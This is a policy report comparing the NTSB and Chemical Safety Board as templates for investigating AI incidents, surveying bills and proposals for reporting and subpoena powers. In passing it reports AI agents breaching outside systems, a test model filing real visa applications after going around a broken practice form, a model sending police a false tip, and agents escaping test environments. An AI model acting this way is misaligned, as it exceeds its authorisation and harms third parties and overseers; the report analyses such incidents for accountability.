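# The Chemical Safety Board and the NTSB as Models for Investigating AI Incidents

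## How the two boards work and how they differ

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) are US federal agencies that investigate why accidents happened. The NTSB covers transport, mainly aircraft but also railways, roads, ships, pipelines and commercial space flight. The CSB covers fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Both are independent of the regulator and the companies involved, and neither can write safety rules, issue licences, order changes or impose fines. Each publishes a report with a "probable cause", a formal statement of why the accident happened (unrelated to the term in criminal law), and safety recommendations, which nobody has to follow.

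People who work on AI policy have looked to the Chemical Safety Board and the NTSB as models since 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board. Members of Congress took up similar ideas in 2026. Such a board would investigate AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. The two existing boards share a legal design but differ in most other ways, so how well an AI board would work depends a good deal on which one it resembled.

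### Why Congress kept investigation separate

The NTSB traces its origins to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the Department of Commerce the job of investigating aircraft accidents. In 1940 that job passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress gathered the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation in 1967 and placed the NTSB inside it. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 moved the board out of the department, because the department had operational and regulatory duties across the transport system and an accident might well expose the department's own failings. Congress reasoned that no agency could do this work properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

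Congress deliberately copied the NTSB when it created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The committee report on the Senate bill, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, gives the reasoning. The committee argued that an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents would be slow to admit that its rules had been too weak. Such an agency would also tend to look for violations, because it can act on those, and pass over causes that broke no rule. The committee wanted a board that would investigate every contributing circumstance and leave fault and liability to the courts.

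The committee also had a more political motive. The same bill gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to write accident-prevention rules, and the committee doubted that the EPA would use that power unless pressed. So it designed a board that could publish proposed rules and oblige the EPA to answer in public. The bill as introduced would have let the EPA administrator and the labor secretary choose four of the five members. The committee removed that provision because a board that took direction from the EPA could not easily press it to act. Although the CSB is "non-regulatory", Congress created it partly to get more regulation.

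The board then took seven years to open. Congress gave it almost no money until the appropriations for 1998, and the board began work in January of that year, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026).

Many companies investigate their own accidents, but *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (2014), from the chemical engineers' professional body (AIChE/CCPS), explains why that is not enough. Catastrophes are so rare that a single firm gets little practice at investigating them. The lessons also tend to stay at the site where the accident happened, partly because publishing them could invite lawsuits, so people running plants elsewhere with the same weakness don't hear about them.

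### An aircraft accident at the NTSB

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, was climbing from Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit opening, tore out of the left side of the cabin. The cabin lost pressure at once. Of the 177 people on board, eight had minor injuries. The NTSB released its final report on 24 June 2025, a little under eighteen months later and within the agency's target of 12 to 24 months, as given in *The Investigative Process*.

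The NTSB's operations centre usually learns of an accident from the media or from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator (NTSB, 2019). Officials then decide how large the response should be. For a major accident, they hold what Informa Markets calls a "Chairman's Call" to review the known details and decide whether to send a full "Go Team" and whether a board member will travel with it. The team consists of specialists on 24-hour call, led by an investigator-in-charge. Each specialist covers one area, such as the engines, the weather, or the crew's health, training and workload before the flight. They set up a command post near the scene, most often in a hotel (NTSB, 2024), and meet every evening to compare progress, with no lawyers or press present.

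Under the NTSB's party system, an agency investigator heads each working group and outsiders staff it. The agency has about 400 employees and well over a thousand new cases a year, so it borrows expertise from organisations with a stake in the outcome, typically the airline, the unions, and the makers of the airframe and engines. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms. The FAA is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the rest, admits only those with relevant technical knowledge, and excludes anyone in a legal or litigation role. Participants sign an NTSB form acknowledging that they must follow the investigators' direction and withhold nothing relevant, and that they can lose party status for misconduct. The parties check each group's factual report before it goes into a public file. They take no part in the analysis or the drafting of the final report, but each may submit its own view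 of the cause, which also goes into the file.

The arrangement seems odd, because a manufacturer's engineers help to establish the facts about the manufacturer's own product. The practical reason for it is that few other people know the product well enough. Keeping the parties out of the analysis limits their influence but cannot remove it entirely, since the people who gather the facts affect which facts are available to analyse.

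The board sometimes also takes public testimony, as it did in a three-day hearing after the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. The NTSB stresses that such hearings only collect facts, and the members do not deliberate there.

The decisive evidence about flight 1282 came from the factory. Investigators found that workers had opened the plug during manufacture without making the required record of its removal, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. The bolts were still missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The investigators did not have the cockpit audio, and the NTSB listed its loss as a separate safety issue.

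Once the staff have drafted a report, it goes either to the board members at a public meeting or to an office director with delegated authority to approve it. Directors approve far more reports than the members do. In 2025 they approved 1,418, while the members adopted 18. In the Alaska case, the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also named a contributing cause, the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits, which had not made Boeing fix a repeated problem. The board issued 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the FAA and repeated five older ones. The finding against the FAA is the kind Congress had in mind in 1974, because the FAA would have had to criticize its own oversight if it had run the investigation.

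### A plant explosion at the CSB

On 12 November 2024 an explosion at the Givaudan Sense Colour plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two employees and seriously injured 11 others. It threw equipment and debris over the fence and damaged nearby homes and businesses. The CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists it among six new investigations that fiscal year.

A CSB case normally starts with a report from the company. Federal rules require the owner or operator of a fixed site to report any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. The chairperson then consults the other board members and decides whether to investigate. Under the CSB's *Board Order 028* (2026), the other members can vote to recall the investigators and cancel the case.

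On site, CSB investigators interview witnesses, collect company records and send chemical samples and equipment to independent laboratories. Chemical Processing reported that the remaining work on the Louisville explosion included testing the raw materials for dangerous reactions, analysing the reactor's pressure-relief system, reviewing process data and examining a recovered vent valve. An air-crash investigator can skip much of this work. The CSB's engineers have to learn how each plant was meant to run before they can say what went wrong there.

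The CSB has no party system like the NTSB's. Its investigators may confer with plant managers, workers, unions and local authorities, and the law gives employees and their representatives a right to take part in inspections. The U.S. Senate committee left everyone else's role to be set by later regulation.

The staff then draft findings, root causes and recommendations. Root causes are usually faults in how the company managed safety, though a broken part or a human error may have set off the event. The members adopt the report by written vote or at a public meeting. Only two of the five seats were filled in May 2026, so a split vote meant no action, as the EPA Office of Inspector General pointed out. The Louisville case was still open at the end of September 2025, after two factual updates. The Senate committee had expected most reports within six months of the accident, but the four that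 the CSB finished in fiscal 2025 took 365 to 465 days from first deployment. After publication, staff at both boards follow up each recommendation, and at the CSB the members vote on when to close it, under *Board Order 022 Recommendations Program*.

### The boards side by side

The staff and budget figures below come mainly from the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and the CSB's performance report. The CSB's 2026 budget figure of $14 million is based on King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, which put it $400,000 below the previous year's $14.4 million.

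| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Department of Transportation Act, 1966 (board created 1967); Independent Safety Board Act, 1974 | Clean Air Act Amendments, 1990 (began work 1998) |
| Members | Five; the president nominates, the Senate confirms; five-year terms | Same, and the law requires technical qualifications |
| Staff, 30 September 2025 | 416 | 42 |
| Budget, fiscal 2026 | $145 million | About $14 million |
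| Duty to investigate | Every civil aviation accident; selected or serious events in other modes | In law, every release that kills, seriously injures or does substantial damage; in practice, a few |
| Type of site | Vehicles built in series, plus track, roads and pipelines | Fixed plants, each different |
| Recording devices | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders; recorders in some other vehicles | No standard device; process data, samples, wreckage and company records |
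| Where recommendations go | FAA and other transport agencies, Coast Guard, manufacturers, operators | EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), state and local bodies, companies, trade associations, standards bodies |

The NTSB has asked for $187 million for fiscal 2027, including a one-time $42 million to move its headquarters. The White House has proposed no funding for the CSB for that year, according to the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

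The CSB's duty to investigate reads as stricter than the NTSB's. The CSB's *Legislative Authority*, which reproduces the statute, says the board must investigate the chemical releases it covers "or cause [them] to be investigated", and may never decline a case in which a release kills or seriously injures a member of the public. But in fiscal 2025, companies reported 120 incidents to the CSB, and it sent investigators to six new cases. The board blames a lack of resources. Since January 2025 it has published short summaries of incidents it could not attend, and the first three volumes contain 81 of them.

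The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, but in 2025 it sent people to the scene in only 242. Its annual report also lists, in an appendix, pipeline and railroad investigations that the law required and the agency did not complete. Even when an agency has a legal duty to investigate everything, how much it investigates evidently depends on its money and staff. The CSB has about a tenth of the NTSB's budget and staff.

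### Which of them an AI developer resembles

The NTSB's budget request lists AI and advanced automation among the technologies that have made transport accidents harder to investigate. But neither board compares its work with investigating an AI company, so the comparison here is this report's own analysis, based on how the boards operate.

The NTSB's method relies on some features particular to aviation. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, so a defect in one may be present in the whole fleet, and they carry recorders. One strong regulator, the FAA, has authority over the manufacturer, the airline and the pilot, so it is the obvious recipient for recommendations. CSB investigators lack most of these advantages. Two plants that make the same product may share little equipment. Much of the information investigators need is commercially sensitive, and the CSB's statute allows a company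 to request confidentiality where disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position. Authority over plants is divided among the EPA, OSHA, and state and local governments.

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) resembles Boeing in that it supplies the same product to many users, so a fault found in one conversation probably exists in all of them. Its servers can log what users asked and what the model did, somewhat like a flight recorder. Investigators could also rerun the same model on the same input as many times as needed, which they could not do with flight 1282.

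This likeness is limited because an AI developer largely decides what its logs contain and how long to keep them, whereas a flight recorder is a standard device whose data the NTSB extracts itself. Customers also build models into their own software, with their own tools and permissions, so the complete system behind an incident may be unique even if other systems use the same model.

In most other respects, an AI developer is more like a chemical plant. Firms train their models in different ways and treat the details as trade secrets. Some incidents will happen on internal systems that the public never sees, much as a chemical reactor fails inside a closed site. No US agency regulates AI developers as the FAA regulates Boeing, so recommendations would have to go to several bodies with partial authority, or to the company itself.

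Flight 1282 doesn't fit neatly on either side of this contrast, and it may be the most useful precedent. It was an aircraft accident, but the cause was undocumented work in a factory. The AI counterpart would be a model that misbehaves in use because of something its developer did in training months earlier and never wrote down. Logs of the incident would show what the model did but not why. To find out why, investigators would have to reconstruct one company's working practices from interviews and internal records, as the CSB routinely does. They would also need help from people who understand the model, most of whom work for the developer. That is a reason to adopt the NTSB's party system, even if most of the other lessons come from the CSB.

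## Who should investigate AI incidents: the competing proposals

When a frontier developer's model misbehaves, the developer does most of the investigating and decides most of what the public hears. Companies give some access to outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced models, but they set the scope, terms and length of that access, as Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. Several proposals would take some of this control away from developers. They differ over who should investigate the cause of an incident and whether the investigator could require a company to act on the findings.

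### An independent board without regulatory power

The idea of a separate board goes back to an opinion article that Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2016. Shneiderman argued that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for independent oversight. Six months later, in the lecture *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017) at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman divided that oversight into three kinds, according to when it takes place. Planning oversight comes before anyone uses the system, as when a zoning board examines a building plan. Continuous monitoring goes on while the system runs, as when the Federal Reserve watches banks. Retrospective analysis starts after something has gone wrong, and Shneiderman's example was the NTSB.

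A National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB would mainly investigate failures after they happen. The NTSB can specialise in this because the FAA certifies aircraft designs before they fly and inspects airlines afterwards. AI has no such regulator, so if a safety board were created on its own, nobody would be clearly responsible for checks before a failure, which is a reason to expect less of it than of the NTSB.

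The lecture slides list the degree of independence, subpoena power and "powers to enforce recommendations", but don't specify how much of each the board should have. Neither the NTSB nor the CSB can enforce its recommendations. Shneiderman also called for open reporting of failures and an end to "hold harmless" contracts, in which a customer agrees not to hold the maker responsible for damage. So Shneiderman evidently expected companies to remain liable for harm even with a board investigating it.

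Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* summarizes a later essay in The Hill in which Shneiderman again praised the NTSB for its prompt investigations and independent reports. By then Shneiderman was also considering other options. The essay asked whether the Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Communications Commission could do the work instead, whether accounting firms could audit algorithms as they audit company accounts, and whether insurers could push for safer software as they have for safer buildings. Shneiderman may have looked beyond an accident board because of the harms the essay describes, which include losing a job, failing to get a loan and being falsely accused of a crime. A biased lending model gradually harms people who may never learn of it, and it leaves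 no crash site for a board to visit. An auditor who samples thousands of decisions would probably find the fault sooner.

A bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, is narrower and deals with events that look more like accidents. He introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had hacked into outside systems. As Johnson describes it, the new board would closely follow the older ones. The president would appoint five members to five-year terms, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would work separately from regulatory review and enforcement, "without assigning legal fault or liability".

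The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also look into near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and gaps in federal oversight. Its power to examine oversight would let it criticize a regulator, as the NTSB criticized the FAA after flight 1282.

Markey argues that the board is needed because companies have financial and legal reasons to keep their failures quiet. As a result, the public learns the details in pieces, and other organisations can't defend themselves against weaknesses they haven't heard of. "We cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures," Markey said. The argument gained some support that week, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. The breach happened in June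 and OpenAI learned of it in August. According to the Australian prime minister, the company told the government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox.

The bill's scope might not cover some of the incidents that prompted it. The Australian portal belongs to a foreign government. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents also breached, is a private company that hosts AI models, so the board might have to treat that breach as a supply-chain weakness in order to take the case. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and went looking for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The incident involved a federal system but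 no hack, so a board limited to attacks could miss it, even though the cause (a model that treated an obstacle as something to get around) may well be the same as in the hacks.

The bill would also have the board coordinate with the secretary of commerce. This tie is much looser than the one the NTSB had to the Department of Transportation before 1974, but it could still matter because the Commerce Department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps write the government's guidance on AI incidents. An investigation could well find that a developer had followed the guidance and that the guidance was inadequate, and the board would then have to criticize the department it coordinates with.

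A second bill followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on it on 18 November, amid a series of technology outages. The bill has bipartisan support, whereas Markey's is a Democratic bill. The outages suggest that the board's workload would also differ, since many of them have nothing to do with an AI agent's behaviour. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The name "review board" is similar to that of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major hacks.

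### An agency whose findings bind

Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would give the investigator much more power. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) argues that a nuclear accident, an attack using aircraft or a leak from a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens can kill thousands of people within months, and that advanced AI could soon do the same by helping someone to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Ortega therefore treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector and borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Ortega doesn't use the chemical industry as a model, although the CSB has long experience of investigating companies whose sites all differ.

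Ortega's regime has three phases. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a person with technical skills but no security training to find and exploit software flaws. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case, whether or not anyone was hurt, so near misses count.

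A developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate an emergency response to limit the harm. The agency then looks for the root cause. It can demand documents, test the model extensively from outside and get some access to the model's internal workings. Finally, it recommends security changes that every relevant developer must make, including those that had no incident.

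This last step would keep lessons from staying with the company that had the accident, as they tend to in the chemical industry. A board's report helps prevent accidents at other companies only if they read it and choose to act on it. Ortega's agency could order them all to fix the same vulnerability within weeks. Waiting for voluntary action is hard to defend if the vulnerability might let someone attack a power grid.

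The drawback is that one agency would both investigate incidents and set requirements. Ortega cites the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rule-making after accidents as precedents, but Congress deliberately gave those jobs to separate agencies. If a single agency ordered a security change after one incident, and the change caused or failed to prevent a second, the agency would be investigating its own order. The Senate committee had the same worry about the EPA in 1990.

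A binding order also does more damage than a recommendation when the investigators are wrong. Ortega acknowledges that current tools for looking inside a model can't reliably explain why it produced a particular output, so investigators will sometimes have to choose among several plausible causes. An engineer who knows better can ignore a mistaken recommendation, but Ortega's proposal would require every developer to build the mistake into its systems.

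The definition of an incident is also a problem, because the developer writes the national security case and so has some control over what will later count as an incident. If a company makes few claims, or vague ones, fewer events will contradict them. Someone in government would need to reject weak cases before release, which would make the agency still more of a regulator. Ortega's proposal also concentrates on models already released to the public, while the visa applications came from a model in testing. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use as well.

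Some members of Congress want the government to have binding powers it can use without waiting for an investigation. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such an order. This power serves a different purpose from Ortega's security changes because it lets officials stop a dangerous model before they know why it misbehaved, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft type while the NTSB is still investigating a crash. An independent board could exist alongside this power, and would probably do better work if it didn't hold the power itself.

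### Required investigation without a named investigator

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, puts less weight on the choice of institution. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, begins with how the public found out about the year's incidents. The information came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers' own disclosures. Existing reporting laws did not reliably bring the incidents to light. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers with the rest of the industry.

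Some of these incidents did lead to voluntary investigations, and GovAI credits them with concrete lessons. Their limited scope left important questions open, however. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
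4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Most of this list would help any investigator. Even a board with subpoena power can't obtain logs a company has deleted or open a case on an event nobody reported. Reporting rules could also take effect before Congress agrees on who should sit on a board, and states can pass their own.

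Under the seventh recommendation, the developer would have to fix the failure but could propose how. This arrangement falls between the powers of Markey's board and those of Ortega's agency. It seems well suited to AI, because the company's engineers are likely to know which repair will work, while a government agency is better placed to require it.

The list leaves open who would carry out the independent investigations. A federal board could do it, or a regulator, or an auditing firm paid by the developer, but some of these would be more independent than others. Congress has already faced this problem in another bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, where an earlier proposal allowed 15 days. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office,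 which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. A safety board funded by Congress has its own weaknesses, but it doesn't rely on the companies it investigates for future work.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress set up a government system for AI incident reports, because the existing databases, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), suit public accountability better than government use. Such a system would help agencies see patterns, such as one kind of failure recurring in models from different companies, but someone would still have to investigate the causes.

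In the meantime, politicians may do some of the investigating. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI firms and press for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. The Republican complaint would be a stronger objection to a new regulator than to a board, because better enforcement only addresses broken rules, and the California officials' answer on Hugging Face shows that a serious incident can fall outside the rules.

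### Investigation by the developer, with reports to the government

The White House has so far left investigations to the companies. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly. A few days later it gave Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, the job of working out how companies should report incidents to federal officials, as Hoefer recounts.

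The day after that, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it generally doesn't if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. Near misses have a separate category. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, so the voluntary guidance appears to cover some events that Markey's board might not.

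Under the guidance, the developer should preserve the evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before resuming operation. These are most of the steps in an NTSB investigation, but the developer carries them all out itself.

There are sensible reasons to leave investigations with the developer. Both existing boards tend to take a year or more over a major investigation, while a developer can shut off an agent's access the same afternoon and may have replaced the model altogether before a board could publish. The developer's staff also built the model and know its training history. Even the NTSB uses engineers from Boeing in its investigations. Secrecy can be justified too, because a detailed public account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help an attacker do the same,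 and it might expose trade secrets or weaknesses in the systems that the agent entered.

Developers' record on speed is mixed, though. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this only in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. A developer can respond within hours once it knows about an incident, but in this case and the Australian one it took weeks or months to find out. An outside board might not have noticed sooner, but it could have investigated why the company's monitoring missed the event for so long, which the company has less reason to do in public.

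An investigator needs the developer's expertise, but this does not justify putting the developer in charge. Under its party system, the NTSB gets technical help from the companies involved but does the analysis itself. An independent board could also protect secrets by using investigators with security clearances and by publishing the cause of an incident without the sensitive technical details.

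Hoefer adds that the most useful report is also the most dangerous for the company to write. It sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what the engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want. A company that has to send such a report to the executive branch may have its lawyers write it. Markey's no-fault clause would only partly ease this problem, because a court could still assign liability even if the board promised not to.

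Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The board would develop tests to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk, and best practices on matters such as cybersecurity and employees who might misuse their access. These duties are mostly what Shneiderman calls planning oversight, not the investigation that the board's name suggests.

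The board would also be much less independent than the NTSB. It would be part of NIST, and its government members would be chosen by NIST, CISA, the NSA and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. Members would need security clearances and could meet in private to discuss classified information, software vulnerabilities or trade secrets. They couldn't vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit. These arrangements are reasonable for writing technical standards, but an inquiry into why a developer's model broke into a government system would need more independence from both the developer and the government.

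A separate part of the bill gives NIST a year to set up a way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report incidents voluntarily. It defines a safety incident broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so many near misses would qualify. NIST would have to protect the confidentiality of anyone affected and link reports about the same event. Such a system might draw out reports that companies would otherwise withhold, especially about minor failures that carry little legal risk.

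The bill is far stricter about access to models before release. A developer would have to give the NSA its frontier model, including the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that failed to do so would get a week's notice to comply, then face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. The government could therefore have a copy of the model that caused an incident and still depend on the developer to report the incident voluntarily.

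## Whether a board could get the facts from an AI company

Proposals for investigating AI incidents disagree first on whether to rely on the developer to disclose what happened or let an outside investigator demand it. The difference matters only if companies withhold facts when they are free to, and if legal powers would make them disclose those facts. The NTSB and the CSB have long had such powers, with mixed results, but the outside researchers who examined the 2026 breach of Hugging Face did not.

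### Subpoenas

Section 1113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the NTSB hold hearings, take sworn testimony and require witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If someone refuses, the board has to sue in a federal district court, which can then punish anyone who disobeys its order. The NTSB can also demand written answers by a deadline from government bodies and anyone "transporting individuals or property in commerce". That wording covers an airline but probably not a manufacturer such as Boeing. An AI law with the same gap might cover a business that uses a model but not the model's developer.

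The CSB's powers are broader. Under 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), it can issue subpoenas and order written answers from anyone who makes, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances. After a serious release, its staff can enter the site, inspect records, processes and controls, and take samples. The board can also use the EPA's information-gathering powers.

A company can delay a board's access to the facts by resisting its subpoenas. On 20 April 2010 a blowout and explosion at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. In 2010 and 2011 the CSB served Transocean with five subpoenas for written answers and records, including documents from the company's internal investigation. Other companies cooperated, but Transocean complied only in part and argued that the board had no authority over the accident. The CSB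 (2013) said the documents would help establish facts that no other agency had examined in detail, including the role of human and organisational factors.

Judge Reavley (2014), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, said that a court generally enforces an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority to issue it, the information is reasonably relevant and the demand isn't unreasonably broad or burdensome. The government's initial burden is "minimal", so Transocean's best chance was to challenge the board's authority.

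The CSB can investigate releases into the air from a "stationary source", but not marine oil spills that the NTSB is authorized to investigate. Transocean argued that its rig was a vessel, which used thrusters to hold its position, and that the accident was an oil spill. The majority of the judges disagreed. They said the rig had stayed at the well for about two months, connected to it by 5,000 feet of drill pipe, and that the board was investigating the gas release and explosion that came before the oil spill. Judge Jones dissented, saying that the vessel was not a stationary source.

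The CSB won at every stage. A district court ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013, and the appeals court refused to suspend that order in July. By then the company had resisted for nearly three years (ISHN, *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB*, 2013). The appeals court upheld the order in September 2014, and in March 2015 it voted narrowly not to rehear the case (Duroni, *5th Circ. Won't Revisit Transocean Deepwater Subpoenas*, 2015).

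A three-year wait would be worse for an AI board, because models change quickly. The limited scope of Markey's bill seems likely to cause such disputes. A developer could argue that its agent was cheating on a test rather than mounting an attack, or that the company it broke into wasn't critical infrastructure. Congress could prevent some of these disputes by basing the board's jurisdiction on what the AI system did, including during testing. It could also require companies to preserve the evidence while they argue about jurisdiction.

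After a 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, the CSB asked about two tanks of toxic chemicals close to where debris had landed. ExxonMobil objected that the tanks had played no part in the accident. A federal appeals court sided with the board in 2019, reasoning that the nearby tanks were among the "circumstances" of the explosion. EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases* describes the ruling as confirming the board's authority to subpoena information about potential future risks. But that authority depended on an explosion having already happened, so a board meant to investigate AI near misses would need a subpoena power that applies when nobody has yet been harmed.

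Developers would no doubt object that their records contain trade secrets. Existing law deals with this mainly by limiting publication, and companies must still hand over the records. The NTSB may disclose trade secrets only in four situations: to another agency for official use, to a congressional committee that asks, in court under an order protecting confidentiality, or to the public to protect health and safety. Before a public disclosure, it must notify the company and let it comment. These rules would suit AI companies reasonably well. Model weights need more protection, because a thief could use them to run the model, and a small agency storing several companies' weights would be an attractive target. Investigators could avoid this risk by working on the developer's premises.

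### No-blame findings and candour

A no-blame investigation can still be harsh, as the NTSB's finding against Boeing over flight 1282 showed. But the board didn't decide whether Boeing was negligent, broke the law or owed anyone money.

People who favour this arrangement hope it will make witnesses more candid. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that safety-critical industries usually separate accident investigation from assigning blame. Within airlines, safety teams generally keep what staff tell them out of disciplinary proceedings, so that people feel able to speak openly. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has argued for separating AI incident reporting from liability. This might ease the problem Hoefer describes, that the most useful report is also the most dangerous for a company to write.

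It's less clear that witnesses would then be candid. Winfield and colleagues describe the principle without measuring its effect, and the European aviation rule they cite protects witnesses more than American law does, because it bars the use of information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. The American boards' conclusions can't be used in damages suits, but most of the facts can, including an engineer's admission that the team knew about a weakness, so a sensible company lawyer would still tell the engineer to be careful.

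A no-blame rule probably wouldn't persuade a reluctant developer to talk. It may help more by letting the board name a cause from the evidence it has, without having to prove negligence.

### Keeping conclusions out of court

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from a matter the report mentions. The CSB's version covers its "conclusions, findings, or recommendations". Neither provision mentions criminal trials or a regulator's enforcement action.

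The NTSB's regulations narrow the bar on using its reports in lawsuits. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes a "Board accident report", which contains the probable cause, from a "factual accident report", which contains the results of the investigator's work. The board does not object to litigants using factual reports, which in a major investigation include those written by the heads of the working groups. A passenger suing over flight 1282 could therefore show a jury the factual evidence about the missing bolts, but not the board's statement of probable cause.

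Lawyers sometimes misjudge which NTSB material a court will admit. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case, Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech. The court threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

If a board's reports could be used as evidence in lawsuits, a single sentence on probable cause could decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies would fight over every draft, and those supplying experts under the party system would have even more reason to steer the fact-finding. Investigators would also spend much of their time in court. The CSB's *Legal proceedings; employee testimony and records production* generally forbids its staff to testify without permission.

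One objection to an AI evidence bar is that it would protect a handful of very rich companies from the people they harm. The objection is stronger for AI than for aviation. A crash victim's family can hire an independent engineer to examine the wreckage, but few outsiders can explain why a frontier model misbehaved, and hardly any can do it without access to the model. The bar would stop plaintiffs from using the board's analysis, which might be the only competent one.

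However, an injured person can still sue the company and use the facts despite the evidence bar. That person may even be better off than if there were no board, because logs and test results that the company would have fought to withhold are already in a public file. The bar also stops the company from showing the jury a finding that the user caused the accident.

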